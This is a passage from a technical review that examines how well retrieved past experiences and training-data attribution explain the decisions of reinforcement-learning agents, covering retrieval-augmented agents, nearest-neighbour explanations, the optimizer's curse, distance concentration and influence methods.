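where $D_i$ measures how far action *i* is from the retrieved failures and $\rho_i$ is a learned estimate of its risk. These cases can't show where the chosen action came from, because the network proposed it. They might help to explain why the robot rejected one of the other proposals.

### A network reads the retrieved cases

In retrieval-augmented reinforcement learning, the retrieved cases become extra input to a network, and training determines what the network does with them. Goyal, Friesen and colleagues (2022), in *Retrieval Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, gave an Atari agent access to 256 recorded trajectories at a time. Eight small units, called slots, each search the recordings with their own query *q*. Every stored moment *j* has a key $\kappa_j$, which summarises what came before it, and a vector $v_j$, which summarises what came after. For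 each slot, the agent computes

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{q\cdot\kappa_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_i e^{q\cdot\kappa_i/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad g = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j ,$$

where *d* is the length of the key. It keeps only the highest-weighted trajectories and moments, adds noise to each slot's result and combines the slots into one vector *u*. It then adds *u* to its own description of the state, $\tilde{s} = s + u$, and the network calculates the value of each action from the result.

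Showing a person the moments with the largest weights α may not explain the agent's action. A large weight means that the moment's summary contributed heavily to the mixture, but the network might have chosen the same action without it. The query also depends on what the slot retrieved earlier, so the same screen can retrieve different moments on different occasions.

Retrieval raised this agent's average Atari score by about 11%. In BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with written instructions, it raised the success rate from 32% to 55% when each task had 50,000 recorded trajectories. Goyal and colleagues also found that in tasks that combine several simpler ones, the agent drew on recordings of other tasks 54% of the time, compared with 21% in the remaining tasks. A viewer might think the agent retrieved these recordings by mistake when they show a needed sub-step, such as fetching a key.

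Humphreys, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Large-Scale Retrieval for Reinforcement Learning*, built a much larger version for Go on a 9×9 board. Their agent searches about 50 million positions from expert games. Each retrieved position comes with the next ten moves, the final board and the winner. The network encodes each neighbour together with the current board, giving a vector $e_i$, and joins the sum of these vectors to its encoding *o* of the board alone:

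$$s = \Big[\,o,\ \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i\Big].$$

From position *s*, the agent explores 200 possible continuations and plays the move it explored most. Humphreys and colleagues found that the neighbours resembled the current board in local patterns and overall structure. A Go player could learn something from them, but couldn't see how the network weighed ten games that may have continued differently, or whether the search then selected a different move from the one the network had favoured.

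When Humphreys and colleagues replaced the retrieved neighbours with random positions, the agent without search played worse than a network that had never used retrieval. The agent with search also got worse, but it still beat the corresponding agent without retrieval. They suggest that the network had absorbed some of the information in the neighbours during training. Relevant neighbours therefore improved the agent's play, but the results are win rates over many games, which don't show whether a given neighbour changed a given move.

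Newer robot controllers use the same basic design. *VICTR* (2026) selects one demonstration by combining visual similarity with similarity in value. *Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (2026) first finds recordings that began in a similar scene, then searches them for the best-matching moment. In both, a trained network takes the retrieved movements as input and outputs its own.

Liu, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Retrieval Help?*, tested how much the choice of demonstrations matters to a robot model of this kind. Across 25 LIBERO tasks, the robot succeeded in 40.0% of attempts when given four demonstrations chosen by image similarity, and in 26.0% when given four random ones. The random demonstrations may have helped the robot, or it may have ignored them. Either way, a demonstration's apparent relevance is weak evidence that the robot relied on it.

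Liu and colleagues also found that retrieval was more accurate on expert recordings than in use. When they searched with moments from expert runs, 87.2% of the retrieved demonstrations came from the right task, compared with 51.8% when they used moments from the robot's own runs. An engineer who checks the display on clean recordings could therefore overrate it.

The networks at the end of this range retrieve nothing. Grachev and colleagues compared the movements of eight such networks, all trained robot models, with the average of the eight nearest demonstrations. They measured agreement by R², which is 1 for a perfect match. New human demonstrations scored 0.78, and five of the eight models scored higher without looking up any demonstrations. A close match between an agent's action and similar past cases is therefore no evidence that the agent consulted them.

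### Turning a shared memory into an explanation

The papers above use memory to improve performance. *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory* (Blakeman and Mareschal, 2022) also tries to use it to explain the agent. Blakeman and Mareschal argue that people explain a task by picking out a few key steps, as a recipe leaves out how to crack an egg, and that an agent's memory can supply a list of such steps.

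Their agent pairs a deep network with a self-organising map, a small set of units that each represent one state and move towards the states they encounter. The size of the network's errors controls how far the units move, so the map comes to represent states that the network evaluates badly. Each unit also stores one value. The agent finds the unit *m* closest to the current state *s* and mixes the two values:

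$$V(s) = \beta\,V_{\text{map}}(m) + (1-\beta)\,V_{\text{network}}(s), \qquad \beta = e^{-\lVert s-m\rVert} .$$

The map has more influence on the decision when the match is closer. To produce an explanation, Blakeman and Mareschal run the trained agent through the task once more without learning. At every step they record the closest unit, its value, the weight β and the action the agent took. If a unit appears several times, they keep only the entry with the highest weight. They then delete every entry with a weight below 0.5 and show the rest in order.

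They tried this in two grid worlds, training 12 agents for 1,000 episodes. Each move reduced the reward by 0.05, reaching the goal added 1, and some squares carried a penalty of 1. They also trained 50 agents on a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to leave it. The main figures show lists from the best agent in each task, and the supplement includes the grid-world lists of all 12 agents.

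Blakeman and Mareschal judged by eye that the grid-world lists contained the essential decisions. The car's lists also make sense. When the car started near the goal, it needed only one push backwards before accelerating up the hill, and when it started further away, the list showed several swings. The length of a list depends partly on the chosen cut-off, since raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 or 0.99 shortens the list.

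### Whether the list shows the key decisions

Blakeman and Mareschal call the stored states key decision points because the network found them hard to evaluate. But a state can be hard to evaluate without being important to get right. Yang, Li and colleagues offer a better definition of a critical state, although in practice they leave the judgement to a language model. A state is critical if there is a large gap between its best and worst actions:

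$$\Delta(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a) .$$

Suppose that all four moves from one square are worth between 0.58 and 0.60, but the network estimates the square's value at 0.10. The map shifts towards this square because the error is large, even though the choice of move hardly matters. From another square, one move is worth 0.70 and another −0.90, and the network's estimate is accurate. The choice matters much more here, but the map shifts little towards the square because the error is small. Large errors and important choices may often coincide, for instance beside a penalty square, but Blakeman and Mareschal didn't measure how often.

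Filtering by β doesn't solve this problem, because β depends only on distance. If the formula uses grid coordinates without rescaling, a weight above 0.5 means that the agent was less than 0.7 of a square from the stored position. The filter therefore selects steps where the agent came close to a stored state, whether those steps were harmless or decisive.

Each unit holds only a state and a value, so the actions in the list come from the record of the final run. An entry such as "here, go up" therefore means that the agent went up when it was near this state. This describes its behaviour accurately, but the agent did not retrieve the instruction from memory, whereas the racing planner does. The states may not be real past moments either, since a unit can settle between several states that attracted it.

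In the car task, memory may have had no direct part in choosing actions. Blakeman and Mareschal say that the mixed value selects actions only when the agent doesn't learn a separate policy, and agents with continuous actions, like this car, normally learn one. If this agent did, the map shaped its policy during training, and the list shows which stored states the car passed rather than which memories it acted on.

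### Teaching an agent and explaining to a person

Blakeman and Mareschal measured how useful the lists were by giving them to untrained agents. Whenever a new agent came close enough to a listed state, it could use the listed action and value. In the grid worlds, five groups of 12 new agents received lists that the best original agent had produced after 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 episodes. Agents with the final list solved both grids in about 250 episodes. Those with earlier lists also learned quickly but usually performed worse in the end.

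In the car task, 50 new agents each received a list from one of 20 runs by the best original agent. They earned more on average than agents without a list, and learned faster and more steadily. The best agent with a list did about as well as the best without one, so the lists mainly helped more agents find a strategy that one agent had already discovered. Lists also helped a different kind of agent that had no map.

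As a control, Blakeman and Mareschal gave new agents random lists of the memories used in the final run, equal in length to the filtered lists. In the grid worlds, the random lists worked almost as well as the filtered ones, so most of the benefit there did not come from picking out key decisions. In the car task, the random lists worked much worse than the filtered ones.

Blakeman and Mareschal suggest that targeted selection matters more in a large state space. Another possible explanation is that the filtered lists helped because their instructions were more accurate, whether or not they covered the important moments. The filter removes entries with a low β, which pair a stored state with an action the car took somewhere else. Comparing the filtered lists with equally accurate entries chosen at random, or with those that had the largest gap Δ, could separate the two explanations.

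The early lists show why teaching is a poor measure of explanation. Blakeman and Mareschal call them misleading because agents that received them ended up with worse strategies, but a list that accurately described a bad strategy would have the same effect. Lists from good agents score better on this test, yet engineers often want an explanation because an agent is behaving badly.

New agents can also use the lists in ways that people can't. They match coordinates exactly and use the stored values to improve their other estimates, which Blakeman and Mareschal think may be why even random lists helped. A new agent only applies a distance rule, although Blakeman and Mareschal write that it can understand the explanations. They didn't test the lists on people, and they expect that people would need another system to translate the list when states have too many dimensions to draw.

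## What retrieved neighbours can and cannot explain in principle

If a network can override or ignore the cases it retrieves, they may have little to do with its action. The claim of interpretability is strongest for an agent like the racing planner, whose action can come only from the retrieved cases. Once we know the memory, the encoder and the ranking rule, we can work out exactly what the car will do in a given situation and why the program chose it.

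### The exact trace and the deletion test

Let *s* be the code of the present situation and *M* the memory. The planner's shortlist $N(s,M)$ holds the ten nearest stored moments. Each moment *i* on it has an action $a_i$ and a score $v_i$, the highest value in the ten steps that followed. When the normal search succeeds, the policy is

$$\pi(s) = a_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_{i\,\in\,N(s,M)} v_i .$$

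An engineer who kept a copy of the memory and the encoder can rerun any decision and get the same action. They can also delete the retrieved moment and rerun the decision to see what the car would have done without it. With a neural-network policy, the equivalent experiment usually requires retraining the network without that experience.

Deleting a single memory can hide its influence, because the runner-up may have the same action. Suppose the shortlist contains two consecutive moments from one recording, both "straight" with a score of 6.3, and the best alternative is a right turn with a score of 5.0. If we delete either "straight" moment, the car still goes straight because of the other one. The car turns right only if we delete both, so we might wrongly conclude from single deletions that neither memory mattered.

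This probably happens often in the racing planner. Consecutive camera views look almost the same, so they are close together on the map. Their ten-step windows also overlap, so they often contain the same peak and get the same score. Deleting whole recordings therefore makes more sense than deleting single moments, and we can count how many we must delete before the action changes. If the car still goes straight after we delete five recordings, its choice has broader support than one that changes after the first deletion.

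A memory can also affect the action without being selected. The planner always keeps the ten nearest moments, so when one is deleted, the eleventh takes its place. If the eleventh is a left turn with a score of 7.0, deleting even the worst moment on the shortlist makes the car turn left. Rerunning the decision with that moment deleted reveals this effect, which a picture of the selected memory can't show.

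All these tests keep the encoder fixed. A deleted moment may have helped train the encoder, so removing it from memory does not show what the car would do if it had never had that experience.

### How different situations get the same code

The trace starts from the code, and the car's encoder gives two pictures the same code whenever their road outlines are identical. A wet bend and a dry one could have identical outlines, even though a car needs to brake earlier on the wet one.

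The neural network that compresses each outline into two numbers can also give different outlines the same two numbers. The shape of the road in the picture depends on at least three independent quantities: how sharply the road bends, how far the car is from the middle, and which way the car is pointing. The network computes a continuous function, and no continuous function can turn three independent quantities into two numbers without giving some different combinations the same result.

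For example, a simplified encoder might describe each situation on the track with two numbers. The first is the angle of the bend to the left plus the angle at which the car points to the right. The second is the car's distance from the middle of the road. A car that follows the middle of the road into a 10-degree left bend gets the code (10, 0). So does a car in the middle of a straight road when the car points 10 degrees too far right. Both drivers see the road lead off to the left, but the first has to hold the turn through the bend, while the second needs only a brief correction. A memory of either situation would be a perfect match for the other.

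The actual planner has some protection because it compares three successive codes, and the view changes differently on a bend than on a straight road. But a history of outlines can't restore information that the outlines never contained, unless that information shows up in how the car moves.

Beohar and Melnik report that their map separates visually distinct scenes well. We would expect this from an autoencoder trained to rebuild outlines without information about actions or rewards. But good visual separation doesn't establish whether the map separates situations that call for different steering. One way to check is to look for pairs of stored moments with nearly the same code and the same action but very different returns. Such pairs could mean that the code omits something important, although differences in later driving could also explain them.

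A person looking at the retrieved pictures sees two full camera images and may decide that they matched because of a kerb or a shadow that the encoder discarded. To learn why the images actually matched, they would need an explanation of the encoder, which is a neural network like the ones that retrieval was supposed to make unnecessary.

The racing car is a relatively easy case because its codes have only two numbers and can be plotted on a flat map. Beohar and Melnik print a collage of road outlines with the map's points laid over it, which roughly shows which shapes count as similar. The Minecraft agents' codes have 1,024 numbers, and no flat map can show all the distances between those codes.

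### Why the neighbours don't show which features mattered

Even if we could read every number in the code, a retrieved case wouldn't show which features affected the decision. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) study this problem mathematically in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*. They call the traditional view that nearest-neighbour models are self-explanatory "overly simplistic", because each neighbour may have hundreds or thousands of features whose relative importance is unclear.

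Their models are classifiers. Every stored example has a positive or negative label, and a new input gets the majority label among its *k* nearest examples. A sufficient reason is a set of the input's features that guarantees its label, whatever values the other features take. If *f* is the classifier, *x* the input and *X* the set of features, then

$$f(y) = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } y \text{ with } y_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in X .$$

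Barceló and colleagues give an example with three yes-or-no features and all eight combinations in memory. The combinations 011, 101 and 111 are positive and the other five are negative. The input 000 is therefore negative, and this decision has two correct explanations with no feature in common. The third feature is a sufficient reason, because every combination ending in 0 is negative. The first two features together are also a sufficient reason, because 000 and 001 are both negative. Showing the nearest neighbour, a stored copy of 000, would reveal neither explanation.

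A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that gets a different label, and the closest one shows the smallest change needed. Barceló and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that uses one neighbour to tell handwritten 4s from 9s. It correctly labels an image as a 4, but altering 13 of the image's 784 pixels changes the label to 9. Those pixels mark the strokes that distinguish the two digits, which the nearest stored 4 would not have singled out.

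Some distance measures make these explanations harder to compute than others. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the ℓ1 distance adds up the absolute differences in each feature, and the Hamming distance counts how many yes-or-no features differ. In the table, "tractable" means computing time grows polynomially with the size of the problem when *k* is fixed. "Hard" means no polynomial-time method is known and most researchers doubt that one exists. Barceló and colleagues consider only odd values of *k*, to avoid tied votes.

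| Task | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Hamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a counterfactual within a given distance | Tractable | Hard | Hard |
| Check whether a set of features is a sufficient reason | Tractable | Tractable for *k* = 1, hard for *k* ≥ 3 | Tractable for *k* = 1, hard for *k* ≥ 3 |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | Hard | Hard | Hard |

Where checking is tractable, it is also easy to find a sufficient reason with no superfluous features by starting with all the features and repeatedly dropping any that are not needed for the guarantee. In the three-feature example, this could leave the first two features or only the third, depending on the order in which features are considered. Finding the smallest set is harder because it means comparing the sets that different orders leave.

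The ℓ2 distance is easier to work with because of its geometry. The points that are equally far from two stored examples *a* and *c* form a flat surface, so an input *x* is at least as close to *a* as to *c* exactly when

$$(a-c)\cdot x \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,(a-c)\cdot(a+c).$$

The inputs with a given label therefore fill flat-sided regions, and standard optimisation methods can find the nearest point in each. Under ℓ1, however, the boundaries have kinks. Barceló and colleagues prove that finding counterfactuals is then hard even with one positive and one negative example in memory, because a fast method would also solve a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone must pack items worth at least half the total value without exceeding a weight limit.

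These results describe the worst case, and practical problems can be easier. Barceló and colleagues tested one-neighbour classifiers on digit images and random data, running optimisation programs on a 2020 laptop. Their results suggest that explanations are practical to compute with hundreds of features and up to a thousand stored examples. Their introduction gives a higher figure of thousands of examples in under two minutes.

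The theorems concern majority votes, whereas the racing planner chooses from its shortlist by value. Some of the ℓ2 geometry should still apply, because the planner also compares straight-line distances. Each possible shortlist corresponds to a flat-sided region of the code space, within which the action stays the same. But a counterfactual found this way might be that the car would have turned right if the second code number had been 0.03 higher, which means nothing to most people.

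The results apply to the encoder's codes and don't extend to the road's width or the image's pixels, where the boundaries between regions needn't be flat. The autoencoder can turn a changed code back into a road outline, and comparing that outline with the original might show what a difference of 0.03 in the code looks like. Beohar and Melnik don't report trying this.

### How one action gets credit for later ones

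The planner copies one action from a recording but scores it by what happened over many steps. In an invented example with a discount rate of 0.9, one recording starts with a swerve that slows the car, so it earns only 0.1 in each of the next three steps before reaching a long straight. In the other, the car drives steadily and earns 0.5 per step.

| Steps after the stored moment | Value after the swerve | Value after steady driving |
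|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.65 | 5.36 |
| 1 | 5.05 | 5.41 |
| 2 | 5.50 | 5.45 |
| 3 | 6.00 | 5.50 |

Steady driving has the higher value at the stored moment, but the planner uses the highest value in the next ten steps. If both values fall after step 3, the swerve scores higher, 6.00 to 5.50. Its slow steps don't lower its score because only the maximum counts. Beohar and Melnik chose this rule so that following the stored points would lead to high rewards, but the car follows them for only one step.

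Scoring each memory by its value at the stored moment would fix this example but leave a more basic problem. We want the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and then driving as the planner drives now, usually written $Q^\pi(s,a)$. The stored return comes from a single occasion and includes the effects of everything the car did afterwards, some of which was random exploration. A later blunder or lucky recovery can therefore make the score misrepresent how good the turn was.

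The score also mixes up the quality of the action with the quality of the position. Similar moments are rarely at exactly the same place, and a car slightly closer to an easy stretch may have a higher value whatever it does. Beohar and Melnik's figures accurately label the number beside each picture as the value of the state. To isolate the action's contribution, we would need its advantage,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

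which measures how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in the same state. Estimating it well takes many recordings of different actions from nearly the same position. Averaging over them would remove some of the luck, but the agent's choice would then no longer rest on one case that we could show to a person.

When the display shows a high score beside a left turn, we can conclude that the planner turned left because of that score, but not that turning left caused the good result.

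### Why the winner's value is usually too high

The planner always picks the option with the highest score on its shortlist, which favours options whose scores are too high by chance. Smith and Winkler (2006) explain in *The Optimizer's Curse* that, in general, if we choose the option with the highest estimated value, we should expect to be disappointed on average, even if none of the estimates is biased.

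Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option *i* and $\hat v_i$ its estimate. If *i*\* is the option with the highest estimate and *b* the option that is truly best, then

$$\hat v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b ,$$

because $\hat v_{i^*}$ is at least as large as $\hat v_b$, and $v_{i^*}$ is no larger than $v_b$. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the chosen option's estimate is too high on average, or at best correct.

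The effect can be large. If ten options are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high. For example, if all ten memories on the shortlist have a true value of 5 and their recorded values vary around it with a standard deviation of 2, the winning memory will have a recorded value of about 8.1 on average, although the car could have copied any of the ten and done equally well.

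The bias shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some figures in the original article that showed the bias shrinking too quickly. In the corrected results, when three options have true values one standard deviation apart, the average overstatement is 0.54 standard deviations and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. When they are two standard deviations apart, the overstatement is 0.21 and the best option is chosen 92% of the time.

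Correlated errors also reduce the bias. Moments from the same recording share most of their later rewards, so a lucky recording raises all their values. If the ten memories come from only two recordings, the overstatement may be closer to 0.56 standard deviations, the figure for two independent options. The planner also takes a maximum over the steps in each look-ahead window, which raises the scores again.

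The same problem occurs in Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method that updates its estimates using the highest estimated value in the next state. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) points out that this value may be high because the action is good or because of chance and estimation errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes a remedy that uses one set of estimates to select the action and another to evaluate it. A retrieval agent could similarly split its recordings into two groups, choose a case from one and estimate the action's value from the other. Ben-Haim summarises Smith and Winkler's own remedy, which is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation so that extreme values are pulled towards that expectation.

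An uncorrected display still correctly shows that the planner chose the memory because its score was the highest. But a person who reads the score as a forecast will usually expect too much.

### When distances stop separating memories

Retrieval depends on some memories being clearly closer than others. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* (1999) that, under broad conditions, the distance to the nearest point approaches the distance to the farthest as the number of dimensions grows. When the two distances are almost equal, calling a point "nearest" means very little.

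Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, gives a calculation that shows why. The squared distance between two random points is a sum with one term for each of the *m* dimensions. If the terms are independent, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average distance grows with the square root of *m*, while the spread around that average stays about the same. The spread as a share of the average is therefore approximately

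$$\frac{\sigma}{2\mu\sqrt{m}} .$$

If the *m* coordinates are independent and normally distributed, distances typically vary by about 0.71/√*m* of their average. That is about 29% for six dimensions, the number of values in the racing planner's three successive codes, and about 2% for 1,024 dimensions. Coordinates in a trained encoder are not independent, so these figures illustrate the trend and don't describe either agent.

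Beyer and colleagues measured the effect with a million random points. The farthest point was on the order of ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions. They also tested about 13,500 real images, each represented by 64 numbers that summarised its colours. In 15% of searches, at least half of the images were no more than three times as far away as the nearest one.

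But a long code can still have meaningful neighbours. When Beyer and colleagues generated points from only two underlying quantities, the distances behaved as they would in one or two dimensions, however many coordinates each point had. Neighbours can also be meaningful if the data form tight clusters and the new situation falls inside one. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) argues that neighbour relations can still reflect the truth even when noise dominates the distances. Camera views from a single track can vary in only a limited number of ways, so an encoder with many dimensions might still work well. Measuring the distances in the agent itself would show whether it does.

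If the distances are nearly equal, a slight change in the input can change which cases are retrieved. Lopez Fune notes that two neighbours may swap places when a disturbance shifts their similarity scores relative to each other by more than the gap between them. An agent that copies the action from its single nearest memory could then act differently after a small change in the light. The racing planner ranks its shortlist of ten by value, so only a swap between tenth and eleventh place can affect its choice.

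### Memories that match too many situations

High-dimensional spaces also tend to contain hubs, which are points that appear among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, counted how often each of 10,000 random points appeared among the five nearest neighbours of the rest. They measured the skewness of these counts, which is zero for a symmetrical distribution and grows when a few points have very high counts. For uniformly distributed points and straight-line distance, the skewness rose from 0.12 in three dimensions to 1.54 in 20 and 5.45 in 100.

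Radovanović and colleagues then examined 50 real data sets. Most had skewed counts, and skew tended to increase with the number of dimensions, but the relationship was weaker than in the random data. Hubs also appear in modern image encoders. In the least affected case that *GICDM* (2026) reports, the most popular 1% of images appeared in lists of five nearest neighbours more than four times as often as the average image, and 10% of images appeared in none. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) warns that hubs that arise only because distances have become similar may not be meaningfully close to their neighbours.

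A hub could be especially misleading in an agent that ranks memories by value. If the hub's return were high, the agent could copy it in many situations that have little in common. Each explanation would correctly show the memory that the agent copied, but a person who saw only one explanation might mistake that memory for a relevant precedent. An engineer could check for this by counting how often the agent copies each memory and in how many different kinds of situation.

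The racing planner is less exposed to hubs than most systems because its codes have few dimensions and its normal search covers only nearby grid cells. Radovanović and colleagues note that hubs don't occur if points count as neighbours only within a fixed distance, and the planner's grid sets a similar limit. But that limit no longer applies when the planner finds no good memory nearby and searches the entire grid.

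### Why one case says little about the whole policy

We can have an exact explanation of one decision and still know little about how the agent behaves elsewhere. Barceló and colleagues describe their own explanations as local because they cover the area around one input, not the whole classifier. A shortlist of memories is local in the same way. The racing car took about 40,000 steps in its third phase and stored them all, so the ten cases behind one decision are at most one in every 4,000 of its stored steps.

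Nearby decisions may not resemble each other either. Within one region, the planner selects the same memory and gives the same steering command, but at the region's edge the shortlist changes and the command can jump. Beohar and Melnik limited the car's steering during exploration to full left, straight and full right, so a tiny change in position can switch the car from one of these commands to another. Someone who has seen an explanation for one side of the boundary might reasonably but wrongly expect the same action on the other side.

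In principle, we could map the entire patchwork, because we can run the planner on any code. But each decision depends on three successive positions, or six numbers. Trying 100 values for each number would mean checking a trillion combinations, although most would never occur on a track. Barceló and colleagues mention research on removing redundant examples from nearest-neighbour classifiers, which could make a whole model easier to understand. Thinning the planner's memory would be harder, because a memory that is never chosen may still keep a better one off the shortlist.

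We would also need to know how the decisions combine. Each action changes the next view, and the next view determines which memories the planner retrieves. The car could weave from side to side even if every correction had a sensible-looking precedent. We would have to watch it drive or simulate the run to find out.

### How far the mechanism answers the four questions

The table below takes the racing planner's normal search and assumes that a person can see the full shortlist with its actions and scores.

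| Question | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What will the agent do next? | Partly answered | The program can compute the action for any given view, but a few past cases don't reveal where the action will change. |
| Why this action rather than another? | Answered | The best nearby case of the other action had a lower score, or the shortlist contained no such case. |
| Which features mattered? | Unanswered | A retrieved case matches the present situation as a whole, and the encoder determines what counts as a match. |
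| Which experience taught the agent to do this? | Partly answered | The trace identifies the recording that supplied the action, but not the experiences that shaped the encoder. |

The shortlisted memories can explain why the planner chose one action over another without justifying the choice. For example, if none of them involves braking, the car didn't brake because the planner had no braking action to copy. Braking might still have been the better choice.

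## Whether similar experiences are the ones that shaped the decision

We can at least identify the recording that supplied each of the racing planner's actions, but no such recording exists for an agent that stores what it learned in network weights. Its designer can still search the training data for a moment similar to the present one, and a viewer will probably assume that the agent learned what to do from that moment. Training-data attribution tests that assumption by estimating which training experiences caused a model's behaviour.

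The past episodes most similar to an agent's current situation can easily differ from the ones that most influenced its decision. Suppose a self-driving car has taken a gentle bend safely a thousand times, and has once left the road after braking late for a sharper one. If it now brakes early on the gentle bend, the most similar episodes are the thousand safe ones. Removing any one of them from the car's past experience would probably change nothing, but removing the accident might stop it from braking early.

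### Testing similar examples on classifiers

Hanawa and colleagues compared fourteen ways of choosing a relevant training example for classifiers of images, text and tables. Their randomisation test, described earlier, checks whether the choice depends on the trained network. They added two tests of whether the chosen example could convince a person. In the identical class test, the example must belong to the class that the network predicted, because a picture of a dog is not a convincing reason for calling something a cat. For the identical subclass test, they randomly merged the original classes into two larger ones. If cats and frogs both end up in class A, a frog is a poor reason for putting a cat there, so only another cat passes.

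Some of the fourteen methods use gradients, which describe how each training example pushes the network's weights. The cosine of two gradients is 1 if the two examples push the weights in the same direction and 0 if the directions are unrelated. The table gives average success rates for four of the methods.

| How the method scores relevance | Randomisation test | Identical class | Identical subclass |
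|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine of gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |

Distance between raw inputs ignores the network, so it can't show why the network gave an answer. The cosine of gradients did best, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it. Its near-perfect score on the class test is less impressive than it looks, though, because the formula favours examples with the same label. For a simple classifier called logistic regression, they show that

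$$\cos(g,g') = \cos(r,r')\,\cos(x,x'),$$

where *g* and *g′* are the gradients of two examples, *x* and *x′* are their inputs, and *r* and *r′* are the classifier's errors on them. When two examples share a label, their errors never point in opposing directions, so the first cosine cannot be negative. With different labels it can be. The score of 0.996 therefore shows that the method finds examples a person would accept, and is not evidence that those examples taught the network its answer.

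Influence functions come closest to measuring which training examples shaped a decision. They estimate how much worse the network would do on the present input if a given example were left out of training. Yet they passed the class test only 37% of the time. Hanawa and colleagues found that a few training images with very large gradients kept coming up, whatever the input. Their recurrence might be an artefact of the method, or they might be unusual cases that really did shape the network. The class test can't distinguish the two, because an example can influence a decision without resembling the input.

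### Why a surprising experience can outweigh a similar one

A short calculation shows how similarity and influence are related. Suppose a network turns an input *x* into a vector φ(*x*), and its output is the weighted sum *w*·φ(*x*). We train it for one step on an example *x* with correct answer *y*, using squared error and a learning rate η, and adjust only the weights *w*. Its output for a new input *q* then changes by

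$$\eta\,\big(y - w\cdot\phi(x)\big)\,\big(\phi(x)\cdot\phi(q)\big).$$

The last factor is the similarity between the two inputs, and the middle factor is the network's error on the training example. A search for similar cases does not account for the error. An example with a similarity of 0.9 and an error of 0.1 gives a product of 0.09, while one with a similarity of 0.3 and an error of 2 gives 0.6, so the less similar example has more than six times the effect.

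*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) argues that a similarity score is exactly the effect of one training step on an artificial objective that leaves out the correct answer. Under the real objective, the effect also depends on the correct answer and the network's current prediction. An experience that the network already predicted well can therefore have a high similarity score even though training on it changed the network very little.

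Similar examples can still matter, especially in groups. In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021), researchers took 500 test inputs and, for each one, deleted the nearest training examples in the network's last hidden layer and retrained the network from scratch. This changed the network's error on the test input and some of its predictions. Deleting examples chosen by influence functions had much the same effect, although the researchers computed the influence functions on only part of the training data, which may have weakened them. The experiment shows that neighbours in a network's own representation can contribute to its predictions, but not that they contribute more than everything else.

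### Retraining without groups of trajectories

Decisions in reinforcement learning often depend on a whole sequence of experiences, so researchers typically explain them with trajectories instead of single data points, as *TREX* (2026) notes. In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (2023), Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues worked with offline agents, which learn only from a fixed set of recordings. They wanted to find the smallest set of trajectories whose absence would make the agent act differently in a given state. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they removed whole clusters of trajectories.

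Deshmukh and colleagues use a sequence model to turn each trajectory into a vector, then group the vectors with a clustering algorithm. For each cluster, they train a new agent on all the other trajectories, keeping every other training condition the same. They then put the original agent and the new ones in the same state and compare their actions. They attribute the decision to the cluster whose removal changed the action most. If several tie, they pick the one whose removal changed a numerical summary of the data set least.

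Deshmukh and colleagues ran tests in a grid world, the Atari game Seaquest and a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. In the grid world, they explain why the agent moves right from one square by showing three trajectories, only one of which passes through that square. They conclude that experiences far from the present state can strongly influence a decision. A search for the nearest stored states could easily have missed those experiences.

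However, the evidence for those particular trajectories is indirect. Retraining shows what happens when a whole cluster is missing. Deshmukh and colleagues then use a similarity search to display the three trajectories in the cluster that best match the current context. They don't report retraining an agent without just those three.

In Seaquest, the retrained agent chose a different action from the original agent in 90% to 94% of states, whichever of the eight clusters was removed, so a changed action is weak evidence that the missing cluster contained the reason for the original action. We would need to know how often two agents disagree when both train on all the recordings but start from different random weights, and the results table doesn't include that comparison. A changed action is stronger evidence in the grid world, where the disagreement ranged from 2% to 14%.

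Deshmukh and colleagues also write that the original agent's estimated value matched or exceeded that of every retrained agent. In Seaquest, however, two retrained agents had higher estimates, 87.3 and 89.2, against 86.0 for the original. The clusters missing from those two agents' training data received 57% of the attributions. An experience can influence a decision without improving it, so this is no contradiction, but most of the attributions were to experiences the agent may have been slightly better off without.

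Ten people who knew the grid world well tried to pick the trajectory that best explained an action. In 70% of cases, they chose one that the method had credited. When asked to mark every relevant trajectory, they rated one of the credited trajectories no higher than a random one. Deshmukh and colleagues treat the mismatch as a reason to use attribution, arguing that people overlook real causes. It could equally mean that the attribution was wrong, and the study can't distinguish these explanations because it takes the attributions as correct.

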